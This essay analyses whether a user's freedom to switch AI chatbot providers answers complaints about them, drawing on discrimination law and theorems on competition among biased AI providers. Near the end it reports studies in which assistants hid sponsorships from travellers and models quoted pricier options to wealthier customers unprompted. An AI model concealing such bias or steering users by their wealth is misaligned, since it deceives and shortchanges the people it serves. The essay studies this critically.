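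That last step concedes too much. An appeal to exit can't excuse Wal-Mart's treatment of a worker who can't leave. Anderson's point also applies to a worker who moves to Costco, since managers make the rules there too. The blog Abandoned Footnotes (2011) explains that this troubles people on the liberal left because they understand freedom partly as having a say in a relationship, so they don't consider people fully free if they can only choose between relationships in which they have no say. Taylor's side can answer that an employer has little arbitrary power if using it would drive staff away. This is a good answer when the employer can't easily replace those who leave.

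Whether the threat of leaving restrains a chatbot provider depends on how many users would leave. Suppose a provider has a million subscribers who each pay €20 a month, or €240 million a year in total. If A leaves, the provider loses €240 a year, which is too little for any manager to notice. If the tenth of users who share A's view all leave, it loses €24 million. So the group can limit the provider's power by threatening to leave, but A alone cannot. The group's members must either become dissatisfied at the same time or organise, and organising is a form of voice. Competition is therefore likely to restrain a provider on price and reliability, where most users want the same thing, and to do much less to protect the views of a small group.

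### The cost of moving falls on the badly served

Suppose that leaving is easy, that A is well informed and that nobody has power over A. A still has to look for another chatbot, compare the candidates, move any stored history and learn new habits. The nine in ten users whom the first chatbot suits do none of this. The burden falls on the people whom the system already serves worst, and someone with unusual needs may face it again with each new kind of product.

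One reply is that somebody has to be inconvenienced, and rewriting the default answers to suit A would only shift the inconvenience to the majority. Another is that people with minority tastes routinely go to more trouble to get what they want. Few people think a supermarket wrongs lovers of rare cheeses by leaving them to find a specialist.

Both replies have some force, but they assume that the provider must either change the system for everybody or let the minority leave. Often it could instead add an optional setting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users share A's view, and moving costs each of them about €30, or €3,000 in total. If the provider could add a setting that suits them for €2,000, the welfare ground itself supports adding it, even though exit is cheap for each person. If the setting would cost €10,000, moving is cheaper. But the 100 still pay the full cost of moving, and the provider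 could refund their €3,000 and spend €7,000 less than on the setting.

Whether the provider owes them that refund is less clear. I doubt it does if the 100 knew about the poor fit when they signed up, since €30 is a modest price and they could have avoided most of it. The case for a refund is much stronger if the provider changed the system after they had come to rely on it, because Nozick's distinction then applies and the provider can no longer answer that they need not join.

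### Wrongs that an alternative does not cure

A baker refuses to serve customers of one racial group. The shop next door sells the same bread at the same price and serves everyone. A customer who is turned away loses perhaps a minute, but most people would say that the baker has wronged that customer and that the shop next door is no defence.

The four grounds do not easily explain this. The customer has not consented to anything, but their welfare is almost unchanged, the baker has no lasting power over someone who can shop next door, and the baker might even claim the liberty to choose whom to deal with. The wrong seems to lie in the refusal itself, which treats the customer as someone of lower standing even if they can buy better bread elsewhere.

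Anti-discrimination law applies even when a customer could go elsewhere. Title II of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles everyone to equal use of restaurants, hotels and theatres regardless of race. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination by anyone who provides goods or services to the public. Neither law makes an exception for a business with a competitor nearby that would serve the customer.

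A defender of the liberty ground can object that association is worth little without some power to refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* discusses a right to exclude alongside the right to exit. In American law, Title II accepts this point by exempting genuinely private clubs. But the baker, unlike such a club, invites the whole public in and then excludes one group. A chatbot built for Catholics excludes no group if anybody may use it.

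A different reply defends the importance of exit by suggesting that discrimination may be so serious because alternatives tend to vanish. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes an association whose members shun one family and also ostracise any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is exercising freedom of association, but together they can produce a stable order resembling apartheid, from which some people have no real exit. On this account, the law guards against widespread exclusion, and one bigoted baker among a hundred decent ones would matter little.

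This is surely part of the reason for such laws. It would also explain why they make no exceptions, since a court would otherwise have to compare the price, distance and quality of the next shop in every case. So the law's wording does not prove that an isolated refusal is wrong. But the customer would have the same complaint even if all hundred other bakers were excellent, and I think that is better evidence that the refusal is wrong than the statutes are.

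This suggests a way to test any complaint about an AI system, which is to ask whether it would remain if the person could switch at once, without expense or effort, to an equally good system that suited them. If not, the complaint was about fit, but if it would remain, the ability to switch does not answer it. A's complaint about assisted dying mostly disappears, because the chatbot gives everyone the same advice and disagreeing with Catholics does not demean them. The complaint would remain if the chatbot mocked A's faith, or gave worse advice to users whose names suggested a particular ethnic origin.

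A harder case is a voice assistant that treats everybody alike but fails to understand one group's accent. British law treats this kind of effect as indirect discrimination, and allows it if the provider can show that its practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A good alternative for those speakers might help to show that the practice is proportionate, but it would not be enough on its own, because the provider would also have to explain why it had not improved the assistant.

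### Three verdicts

"They could have left" can therefore support three different verdicts, and they have different consequences for the provider.

First, a way out might mean that no wrong was done. This holds only if the person had the way out from the beginning, with enough information to use it, and a better fit would remove the complaint. If A signs up knowing how the chatbot approaches moral questions, and Magisterium AI is available and good enough, the provider owes A little beyond an honest description of its product.

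The second is that exit reduced a wrong. Suppose the provider had promised A a setting that follows Catholic teaching, then quietly removed it. A notices after three months and moves the same day. Because moving was easy, the bad advice lasted three months instead of three years, so the provider has less to make up for. But it still broke a promise, and even though A was free to leave, it owes A something for those months and for the trouble of moving.

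The third is that the wrong remains in full, however good the alternative. The baker's customer can make this complaint, and so can a user whom a chatbot serves worse because of their ethnic origin. Families who left the segregated South often gained a great deal, but their gains did nothing to justify segregation. Nozick similarly says of emigrants from Russia that no friend of liberty ever thought the existence of America made the tsars' practices legitimate. A provider in this position has to stop what it is doing, even if everyone it has wronged has already found a better system.

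## Whether rival providers with different biases can serve one user well

So far A has had to hope that somebody already offers a system that fits, but competition might create one. If one provider wants to push users towards its own product and a rival wants to push them towards another, each may have to offer honest help to stop the other from succeeding. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth, Emily Ryu and Mirah Shi formalize this idea and prove that a user can do almost as well with several biased providers as with one that shares all the user's aims, as long as the biases differ in the right way.

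### How the game works

The theorem builds on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about what an informed party chooses to reveal to somebody who will then act. A user must choose an action, such as which drug to take, and the best choice depends on facts the user doesn't know. Several providers have systems with information about those facts, and the providers also care what the user does. A drug company that runs a medical chatbot, for example, wants doctors to prescribe its own drug.

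Collina and colleagues study three versions of this situation. In two of them the user consults every system before acting. The third is closest to the switching argument, because the user picks one system and stays with it:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system will reply to anything the user might write. In practice this means training a model and releasing it.
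2. The user compares the systems and picks the one that would serve them best on average.
3. The user talks to that system, learns what they can, and acts.
4. The user and all the providers receive their payoffs, which depend on the user's action and on the facts.

A provider's payoff does not depend on whether the user picked its system. A drug company gains when a doctor prescribes its drug, even if the doctor got the idea from a rival's chatbot.

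The theorem is about equilibria, where no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. It compares the user's result with a benchmark, *U*\*, which is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider, one with the same information as the others but with exactly the user's aims.

### The condition and the theorem

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility, between 0 and 1, from taking action *a* when the facts are *y*. Let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be provider *i*'s utility from the same outcome. The market alignment condition holds within ε if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts:

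|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

In other words, some weighted mixture of the providers' aims comes within ε of the user's aims, even if no single provider's aims come close. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to know them. Collina and colleagues make them add up to 1 for convenience, but the theorem below holds whatever their sum. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change anybody's preferences.

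The ban on negative weights matters more. If a single provider wants the exact opposite of what the user wants, a weight of −1 would turn its utility into the user's, but that provider has no reason to help.

If the condition holds within ε, the user's expected utility in every equilibrium is at least *U*\* − 2ε. For instance, if the benchmark *U*\* is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the user's expected utility is at least 0.8.

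To prove this, suppose the market has settled and the user gets less than *U*\* − 2ε. Any provider could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use, and the user would immediately pick its system. Since the market has settled, switching would not raise any provider's payoff.

Each of these inequalities still holds when multiplied by the provider's weight, because no weight is negative. Adding them up shows that the weighted total of the providers' payoffs is also no higher under the aligned rule than it is now. This total matches the user's utility, apart from the constant, to within ε. The aligned rule therefore can't be better for the user by more than 2ε, with one ε for the error on each side, which contradicts the starting assumption. When a user is doing badly enough, any big improvement for the user also benefits at least one provider, and that provider will offer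 it.

### Two drug makers whose biases cancel

Suppose drug X cures half of the patients with some illness and drug Y cures the other half. Only a chatbot can tell which drug a patient needs. A patient's benefit is 1 with the right drug and 0 with the wrong one. Each drug's maker values an outcome at 0.4 times the patient's benefit, plus 0.6 if the patient takes its own drug.

If the maker of X runs the only chatbot, it does best by recommending X to everybody. Patients have no reason to think Y is better, so they take X. Half of them benefit, so a patient's expected benefit is 0.5, the same as from tossing a coin. The maker puts a weight of 0.4 on patients benefiting and 0.6 on patients taking X, so its payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. Honest advice would give it only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

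While everybody takes X, the maker of Y has a payoff of only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose it now enters with a chatbot that recommends Y to all patients who need Y and to 80% of those who need X. That chatbot is still badly biased, but patients prefer it because it is right for 60% of them. The payoff to Y's maker rises to 0.78, while that of X's maker drops to 0.30. X's maker then has to offer an even more honest chatbot.

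| Patients who get the right drug | Payoff to the maker whose chatbot they use | Payoff to the other maker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In every row but the last, the maker whose chatbot patients are not using can gain by offering slightly better advice. This competition stops only when both chatbots are fully honest, so the patient ends up with 1 instead of 0.5.

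The market alignment condition holds exactly here, with ε = 0. Each patient takes one drug, so the two makers' payoffs always add up to 0.8 times the patient's benefit, plus 0.6. Multiplying each maker's payoff by 1.25, adding the results and subtracting 0.75 gives the patient's benefit. The makers' interest in their own sales cancels out because a patient who takes X does not take Y.

### Rivals that share a bias

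In a variant of the example, the two drugs work equally well, but 40% of patients need no drug. The makers share the revenue, so each values an outcome at 0.4 times the patient's benefit, plus 0.6 if the patient takes either drug.

Suppose both chatbots recommend a drug to everybody. The advice is right for 60% of patients, and each maker gets 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.84. A maker that switched to honest advice would attract every patient, but its payoff would fall to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Partly honest advice would give it a payoff between the two. So neither maker changes its advice, and the patient's expected benefit stays at 0.6. Adding more makers with the same stake would not help, because they would have no reason to give honest advice either.

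The condition fails because every maker prefers that a healthy patient take a drug, and any mixture of their preferences with no negative weights also favors the drug. The smallest possible ε is 0.5, which reduces the guarantee to 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

Honesty is also a stable equilibrium. If two makers already give honest advice, neither can change what patients get by turning dishonest alone. But a market that starts out dishonest cannot reach that equilibrium, because the first maker to become more honest would lose by doing so.

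A provider with a different bias would help. Suppose a health insurer, which pays for the drugs, values an outcome at 0.4 times the patient's benefit, plus 0.6 if the patient takes nothing. As the only provider, it would be no better than the makers. It would tell two-thirds of the patients who need a drug that they don't, and the expected benefit would again be 0.6. If it misled any more of them, patients would stop believing it. But when the insurer competes with makers that recommend drugs to everybody, its payoff is only 0.24, and honest advice would raise that to 0.64. The payoffs of the insurer and a maker again add up to 0.8 times the patient's benefit, plus 0.6, so only full honesty is stable. The patient is therefore better off with one insurer and one maker than with a hundred makers.

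The makers in this example earn nothing from the chatbots. If the maker whose chatbot a patient picked also collected a small fee, the bad equilibrium would collapse even without the insurer. A maker with no users could offer slightly better advice, lose almost nothing on drug sales, and win the fee. Its rivals would have to improve their own advice in response, and this would continue until the advice was honest. This is encouraging for ordinary chatbots, whose providers want subscribers and mostly don't care what a particular user decides. But competition for fees improves advice only if users can tell which advice is better.

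Opposed biases also do little good if the providers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The suspect is guilty with probability two-thirds, and the judge values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1. The two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, so the condition holds. But suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents every innocent suspect, and half of the guilty ones, as innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, the same as if she listened to nobody and convicted everyone. With full information she would get 2. So a user who consults two biased chatbots may gain nothing if each provider designed its chatbot without considering the other.

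### Does the condition hold for real models?

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold by accident. If every developer tries to match the user's values and errs at random, the errors should average out. For a decision with 10 possible actions and 10 possible sets of facts, their formula requires 415 independent models to be 95% sure that a plain average comes within 0.1 of the user. Even then, the theorem only guarantees the benchmark minus 0.2. The formula is a cautious bound, and a well-chosen weighted average may need far fewer models. Still, no market has hundreds of independently developed leading models, and the leading models that do exist tend to make similar mistakes.

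They tested the idea by creating many imperfect versions of one set of values. In the first test, on moral judgements, the "user" was GPT-4.1 mini, a language model told to score 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an everyday person with common sense would. A larger model rephrased these instructions in 100 ways, and each variant represented one provider. In the second test, on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the user was the average human rating of each film, and the providers were 100 variants of a prompt to rate films like an average viewer.

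The researchers then looked for the mixture of variants, with no negative weights, that came closest to the user, and tested it on items not used to fit the weights. The mixture's mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single variant's on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. It gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 variants on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Results were similar when the variants came from six distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ethics, or an action fan and a romance fan for films.

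A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single variant. This is evidence against the misses being random, at least for films, because a plain average removes random misses. The theorem can still apply, since it allows unequal weights.

Collina and colleagues ran a further test on real people's opinions, using data from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models. They took 50 random respondents from each of four surveys and tried to match each person's answers with a mixture of the models' answers. The best mixture consistently came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

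These data are old and cover only nine models, all from OpenAI or AI21 Labs. The most recent OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, is now several generations out of date, and the surveys go back to 2017. Santurkar and colleagues also found that all nine models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. A mixture of models can correct for this only if the models miss a group's views in different directions.

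Squared error can also make a mixture look better than it is. Suppose a survey question has two possible answers, and two models always give opposite answers with complete confidence, each being right half the time. Each model's average squared error is 1 (0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong). An equal mixture of the two gives each answer a probability of one half, so its squared error is always 0.5. This is half the error of either model, even though the mixture contains no information about the person answering. Some of the improvement in the polling test could come from such hedging.

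The tests also don't match the theorem, because they measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all outcomes. A mixture that is exactly right about 999 scenarios and off by 0.5 about the last has a mean squared error of only 0.00025, but its ε is 0.5, which makes the guarantee worthless. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof only needs the condition to hold for outcomes that could arise in an equilibrium or under the aligned rule. An error about something no user would ever do is therefore harmless, but an error about a rare and important decision, like the one A's father faces, may still matter.

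### Simulated markets

Collina and colleagues also simulated markets with up to six providers to see whether competition works as the theorem predicts. Two of the three markets used invented preferences. In the third, six providers, each with the tastes of a different film fan, recommended films to an average viewer. Each provider started with the rule it would choose as a monopolist. Providers without the user then took turns making better offers, as the drug makers did above, until no provider could gain. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

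The user never did worse than the theorem's lower limit. A few cases fell exactly on the limit, so no better general guarantee is possible, but most were well above it. The user did better with a smaller ε and with more providers. In most cases, much of the gain came from adding a second provider. This fits the drug example, where a single rival with an opposed bias was enough.

The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition "does not always" help when the condition fails. The film market is also a low-stakes test. Within any genre, the average viewer's utility differs by at most 0.13 between the best and worst films on offer, so even poor advice can do the user little harm.

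### What the theorem asks of users and providers

Economists already knew that competition between persuaders sometimes, but not always, brings out the truth. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Gradwohl and colleagues found that two rivals are enough to fully inform a listener who hears only one of them. Their result assumes that rivals are unsure of each other's aims and that any of them might share the listener's aims completely. Collina and colleagues need neither assumption. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Ravindran and Cui show that rivals with directly opposed interests typically reveal everything, but also cite settings in which competition reduces what people learn. According to *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), earlier research found that the effect of competition depends on the information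 environment.

The theorem assumes that the user knows every system well enough to calculate its average value, ask it the best possible questions and draw the right conclusions from the answers. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a less calculating user, who reports their beliefs honestly and usually takes the action that looks best. This user must still update their beliefs perfectly after every message. The guarantee in this version has extra error terms and requires an assumption about how the user's information overlaps with the providers'.

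Collina and colleagues' model requires providers to keep to the rules they commit to. This fairly describes an AI model with fixed weights. It fits less well when a provider can change a chatbot's instructions overnight, or when an AI agent remembers its users and adapts to them. A chatbot could then give excellent advice while a user is comparing systems and worse advice afterwards. Collina and colleagues accept that their model may not suit such systems.

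*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models what can happen when users can't check quality in advance. A user's AI agent compares recommendations from rival platforms. The platforms earn more when users choose them, so they are competing for customers rather than influence. Each platform can exaggerate how well its item suits the user, who learns the truth only about the item they choose. Without any record of past exaggeration, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect match, which leaves the user to choose at random.

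Suppose four platforms offer items worth 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to the user. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5, so a user who would otherwise have stayed with the second platform is worse off, on average, with the wider choice. The fee in the second drug example is not a reliable fix for a similar reason, since a maker can win it by claiming to be honest if patients can't tell whether the claim is true.

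Zheng and colleagues find that keeping a record of each platform's past exaggerations helps, but the user has to build a separate record for every platform, so the number of interactions guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In their simulation of an artificial market with 16 platforms, average utility ended 0.048 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than if users had stayed put, though about a third of users still lost out. In a market based on Amazon product data, the records again reduced the damage from exaggeration, but they could not establish that users gained on average from the wider choice. These results concern shopping recommendations, and users may find it even harder to judge the quality of moral or medical advice afterwards.

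The original theorem also assumes that all providers have the same information. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* removes this assumption, but its benchmark uses only what the relevant providers all know. If only one hospital chain's chatbot has certain trial data, competition is not guaranteed to give the chain a reason to share it. The paper also addresses the harder case of many users with different aims, whom the original theorem treats as a single user.

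### Biased providers and well-behaved systems

The theorem gives a reason to tolerate misaligned providers, but not to tolerate badly behaved systems. In the first drug example, the makers' aims are still misaligned once the market settles, because both want to sell as much as they can, but their chatbots give every patient the right advice. If A were in such a market, premise 1 of the switching argument would be false, because the system A picked would fit A well.

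So if A's chatbot gives bad advice, its provider can't defend that advice by citing the theorem, because the bad advice is evidence that one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Perhaps the rivals share the same bias, or A can't tell their systems apart, or the market has not settled. For example, travellers who knew that their flight-booking assistant favoured sponsors could switch to an honest one, if any provider had a reason to offer it. But the models that Wu, Liu and colleagues tested often hid the sponsorship, which would leave travellers unaware that they had a reason to switch.

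The guarantee also covers only the system that a well-informed user would pick. Someone who stays with a worse one out of habit, or because an employer chose it, gets no protection from the theorem, even if an excellent system is available.

A's complaint about assisted dying fits the theorem less well than the commercial cases do. The drug makers have opposing stakes in what the patient takes, but a chatbot's provider probably has no stake in what A's father decides. If none of the providers cares, no mixture of their aims can resemble A's, and the theorem guarantees nothing. A then has to rely on providers wanting the subscriptions of people who share A's view.

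## Whether the same market can serve many different users

The theorem about rival providers covers a market with one user. Real providers serve millions of people who want different things, and an improvement that attracts one user may also help someone the provider would rather keep uninformed. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi ask when competition still serves every user well, which depends largely on whether providers can treat users differently.

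A market can be personalized or anonymous. In a personalized market, each provider sets a separate conversation rule for every user, which is possible when a chatbot has accounts and memory. In an anonymous market, each provider has one rule for everybody, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download or sells access without knowing who is asking. As before, each user picks one system after the providers have committed to their rules, but a provider's payoff can now depend on what all the users do.

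### A separate contest for each user

The weak market alignment condition has two parts. The first is that each provider's payoff splits, nearly, into separate parts for separate users. Let *F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) measure how much provider *j* likes user *i*'s action *a*ᵢ when the facts are *y*, and let λⱼᵢ be the weight that the provider gives to that user. Then for every combination of actions and facts:

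|*U*ⱼ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *y*) − (λⱼ₁*F*ⱼ₁(*a*₁, *y*) + … + λⱼₙ*F*ⱼₙ(*a*ₙ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ)| ≤ εₚ

The other part is that each user's utility is nearly a weighted mixture of what the providers want from that user:

|*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) − (*w*₁ᵢ*F*₁ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + … + *w*ₖᵢ*F*ₖᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ᵢ)| ≤ εᵤ

No weight may be negative, and a provider that counts towards a user's mixture must give that user some weight in its own payoff.

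If the condition holds in a personalized market, user *i*'s expected utility in every equilibrium is at least *V*ᵢ − 2εᵤ − 2εₚμᵢ. Here *V*ᵢ is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the relevant providers share, and μᵢ is the sum of *w*ⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ over those providers.

To see why, suppose that A is doing worse than this. Any provider could offer A the ideal system and leave everyone else's system alone. A would choose it and nobody else would act differently, so each provider need only consider whether it prefers what A would now do. In equilibrium, no provider gains by making the offer. Adding up their preferences with the weights *w*, as in the one-user proof, then shows that A cannot be far below the ideal. Personalization therefore allows the argument to be applied to each user separately. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition,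 and adding others, whatever their aims, does not weaken the guarantee.

### One system for everybody

The same condition is not enough in an anonymous market. Suppose two rival garages face the same fault in a popular car, and the fault has ten equally likely causes. A garage gets 0.9 for the right repair, 0.1 for turning the car away and nothing for a wrong repair. Two AI providers know the cause. Each backs a different garage and wants it to make the right repair, but cares twice as much that the other garage turns the car away, so it gets 1/3 for the first outcome plus 2/3 for the second.

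If both providers stay silent, a garage that guesses gets 0.9 × 1/10 = 0.09 on average, which is less than the 0.1 it gets by turning the car away. Both garages therefore turn the car away, and each provider gets 2/3. If a provider published the cause, both garages would make the right repair and each provider would get only 1/3. A hint wouldn't help the provider either. If it led the garages to attempt a repair with probability *p*, the provider would get at most *p*/3 + 2(1 − *p*)/3, which falls as *p* rises. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each garage gets 0.1 when it could have had 0.9.

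| What the providers do | Each garage gets | Each provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| Both tell everybody | 0.9 | 1/3 |
| Each tells only its own garage | 0.9 | 1/3 |

The weak condition holds exactly here, because each garage's utility is 0.9 times what its own backer wants from it plus 0.1 times what the other provider wants from it. The garages don't disagree with each other about anything. The failure comes entirely from the providers' aims and the requirement that they tell both garages the same thing.

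In a personalized market, the providers would not stay silent. One could raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1 by privately telling its own garage. The other would then get nothing until it did the same, after which each would get 1/3. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result about prices, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete so hard that customers gain.

The anonymous market could also end with both providers publishing the cause. If both already do, one of them changes nothing by stopping, because the garages can use the other. But if neither publishes it, neither has a reason to start.

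Strong market alignment rules this failure out by requiring each relevant provider's payoff to be nearly a mixture of the users' own utilities:

|*U*ⱼ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *y*) − (λⱼ₁*u*₁(*a*₁, *y*) + … + λⱼₙ*u*ₙ(*a*ₙ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ)| ≤ ε

Again, no provider may give any user negative weight, and every user needs at least one provider that gives them positive weight. The garages' backers fail this test because each gains when the other garage does badly. A third provider that earned a little whenever either garage did well would pass, and it would publish the cause.

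Under the strong condition, if the providers can reveal everything they know, each user gets at least *V*ᵢ − 2ε/λ\*ᵢ, where λ\*ᵢ is the largest weight any relevant provider gives that user.

### When a new user arrives

In a personalized market, existing users keep the same guarantee when somebody new joins, even if the newcomer's aims break the condition. That newcomer gets no guarantee, but a provider can mislead them without changing what it tells anyone else.

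In an anonymous market, one new user can make the service worse for the others. Collina and colleagues give an example with a single provider and two equally likely states of the world. The user gets 1 for the right action, 0 for the wrong one and 2/3 for a safe one. The provider's payoff is half the user's utility, so it reveals the truth and the user gets 1. Then a second user arrives with the same preferences, but the provider wants this user to choose the safe action and gives that goal half the weight in its new payoff. The provider now gets 1/4 if it reveals the truth and 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 if it reveals nothing, so it reveals nothing and the original user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

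Something similar could happen if a company offered its chatbot in a country whose government rewarded the company for keeping people uninformed. If the company used one model worldwide, users elsewhere would lose the information too. But the example has no rival provider, so it shows only that the guarantee can fail, not how often it would fail under competition.

### A test with opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on polling data from Santurkar and colleagues, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. They measured a group's utility from an answer as the share of its members who gave it, and a model's preference for an answer as the probability the model assigned to it. The questions came from a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy.

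Under the weak condition, mixtures of models again beat the best single model. The hardest groups to fit were very conservative people among political groups, Protestants (in the 2017 survey) and agnostics (in the 2021 survey) among religious groups, and people who earned $100,000 or more among income groups in 2021. Errors for these groups were 5% to 20% above the average for their category. Protestants and high earners are not small or poor groups, so a bad fit is not only a problem for groups too small to matter commercially.

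Errors were 30% to 40% larger under the strong condition than under the weak one for a comparable number of models, though the comparison is rough because the two tests fit different quantities. Under the weak condition, several models combine to match one group, so their slants can offset each other. Under the strong condition, each model has to resemble a mixture of the groups on its own, so an oddity that no group shares remains as error. For example, Santurkar and colleagues found that one OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is hard to reproduce by mixing the more divided opinions of real groups.

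Poor coverage was a bigger problem than error. The guarantee for anonymous markets subtracts 2ε/λ\*ᵢ, so it is weaker for a group that no model gives much weight. With only one model, 1/λ\*ᵢ for the worst-covered political group was about 7 for the best model and more than 10,000 for the worst. Even a factor of 7 would remove 0.7 from the guarantee if ε were 0.05. One or two extra models greatly reduced the factor, but religious groups needed four or five. Mormons and Jews depended heavily on a few models, so losing one of these could matter much more to them than to other groups.

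The test does not cover groups that providers neglect, because it assumes that every provider values all groups equally. It also treats each group as one user, so it would count a Catholic who disagrees with most Catholics as well served by a system that matched the majority.

### Groups that providers hardly value

The guarantee for personalized markets gets weaker as a provider's interest in a user falls, because λⱼᵢ is in the denominator of μᵢ. Suppose there are two providers, each with *w*ⱼᵢ = 0.5, and εₚ is 0.001. If both give a user a weight of λⱼᵢ = 0.1, then μᵢ is 10 and the user loses at most 2 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.02. If both give the user a weight of 0.001, μᵢ is 1,000 and the bound rises to 2, which guarantees nothing because utility only runs from 0 to 1.

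An empty guarantee doesn't prove that the user will be badly off. But tailoring a system costs money, and that cost, which the model omits, is a good reason to expect it. If a better system for user *i* costs each provider *k*, the proof still works, but the guarantee drops by a further *k*μᵢ. With *k* = 0.001, the drop is 0.01 for the user whom providers value and 1 for the user they hardly notice. The weight measures what a user is worth to a provider, so a large group that spends little can be in the same position as a small group.

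Anonymous markets have a similar weakness. When a provider cannot reveal everything at once, it can use its first message to ask who the user is and then act as that user's ideal system. Users have no reason to lie, but asking uses up one round of conversation for everyone. The provider must weigh the gain to one group against small losses for everyone else, and if the group is small enough, the losses always outweigh the gain. If the round is worth up to 0.005 to each user and the provider gives A's group a tenth of its total weight, the guarantee for A's group falls by up to 9 × 0.005 = 0.045. If the group has a thousandth of the weight, the guarantee could fall by 999 × 0.005, or about 5, which leaves no guarantee.

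These theorems still assume that providers care what users do, but A's provider probably just wants subscribers. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study a market closer to this one. Each platform chooses one model from a shared pool and offers it to everybody, and users go to the platform that suits them best. A platform earns more when it has more users and when it serves them better.

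Suppose 90% of users get 0.9 from model M and 0.3 from model K, while the 10% in A's group get 0.3 from M and 0.9 from K. If *N* platforms all offer M, each earns (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3)/*N* = 0.84/*N*. A platform that switched to K would lose the majority but win all of A's group, earning 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With nine platforms, staying with M earns 0.093, so nobody switches. With ten, staying earns only 0.084, so one platform switches to K. A's group therefore gets a system that fits it only once the market has ten platforms. With nine, a provider can truthfully say that A has eight other platforms to choose from, but they all offer M and fit A equally badly.

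Wei and colleagues give a general formula for how large a majority must be before every platform can settle on the majority's favourite model. In this example, the formula gives a threshold of two-thirds regardless of the number of platforms, so all ten would stay on M. The formula seems to be wrong because it does not account for a platform having the minority to itself if it abandons the majority.

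Adding models does not necessarily help either. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, two platforms serve two groups of equal size with different models, and average utility is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84. In their experiments with image generators, a new model increased variety if it was distinctive, but a close substitute for the leading models tended to reduce it.

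### What tailoring requires

If each platform could give M to the majority and K to A's group, A would not have to wait for a tenth platform. But the platform would first have to know which group A belongs to, and chatbots mostly learn this by storing what users tell them. According to a 2025 update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), free users got a "lightweight" short-term memory, while paying users got one that builds a longer-term understanding of them. Free users, who are worth least to the provider, therefore get the least tailoring. But providers don't have to divide users this way. Notebookcheck reports that Claude's memory has been free for everyone since March 2026, and that users can edit, pause or erase it.

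Companies want to know more about people than what they type into a chat. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) describes an optional ChatGPT feature that records the apps and websites a person uses. A company can use such data to target advertising and to improve its answers.

Knowing more about a user can also make a system serve them worse. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of invented customers who all made the same requests. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier customers without being told to. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average difference was $198 on a flight and $284 a month on health insurance. Wealthier people may well prefer a better seat, so a difference alone does not show harm. But when customers asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's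 recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy customers and $128 for poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Hiding the customers' financial details removed most of the difference. Hiding other details, such as their jobs, usually did not, and in one case increased the gap in insurance costs by 40%. A firm price limit worked for most of the capable models.

Tailoring also makes it harder for users to compare systems, which the theorem requires them to do, because each user sees only their own version. A wealthy traveller whose assistant recommends a $336 flight cannot tell that it recommends a $128 one to somebody else. In an anonymous market everyone gets the same system, so users can learn from each other's tests and complaints. Without competition, tailoring also lets a provider use what it knows about each user to mislead each one differently.

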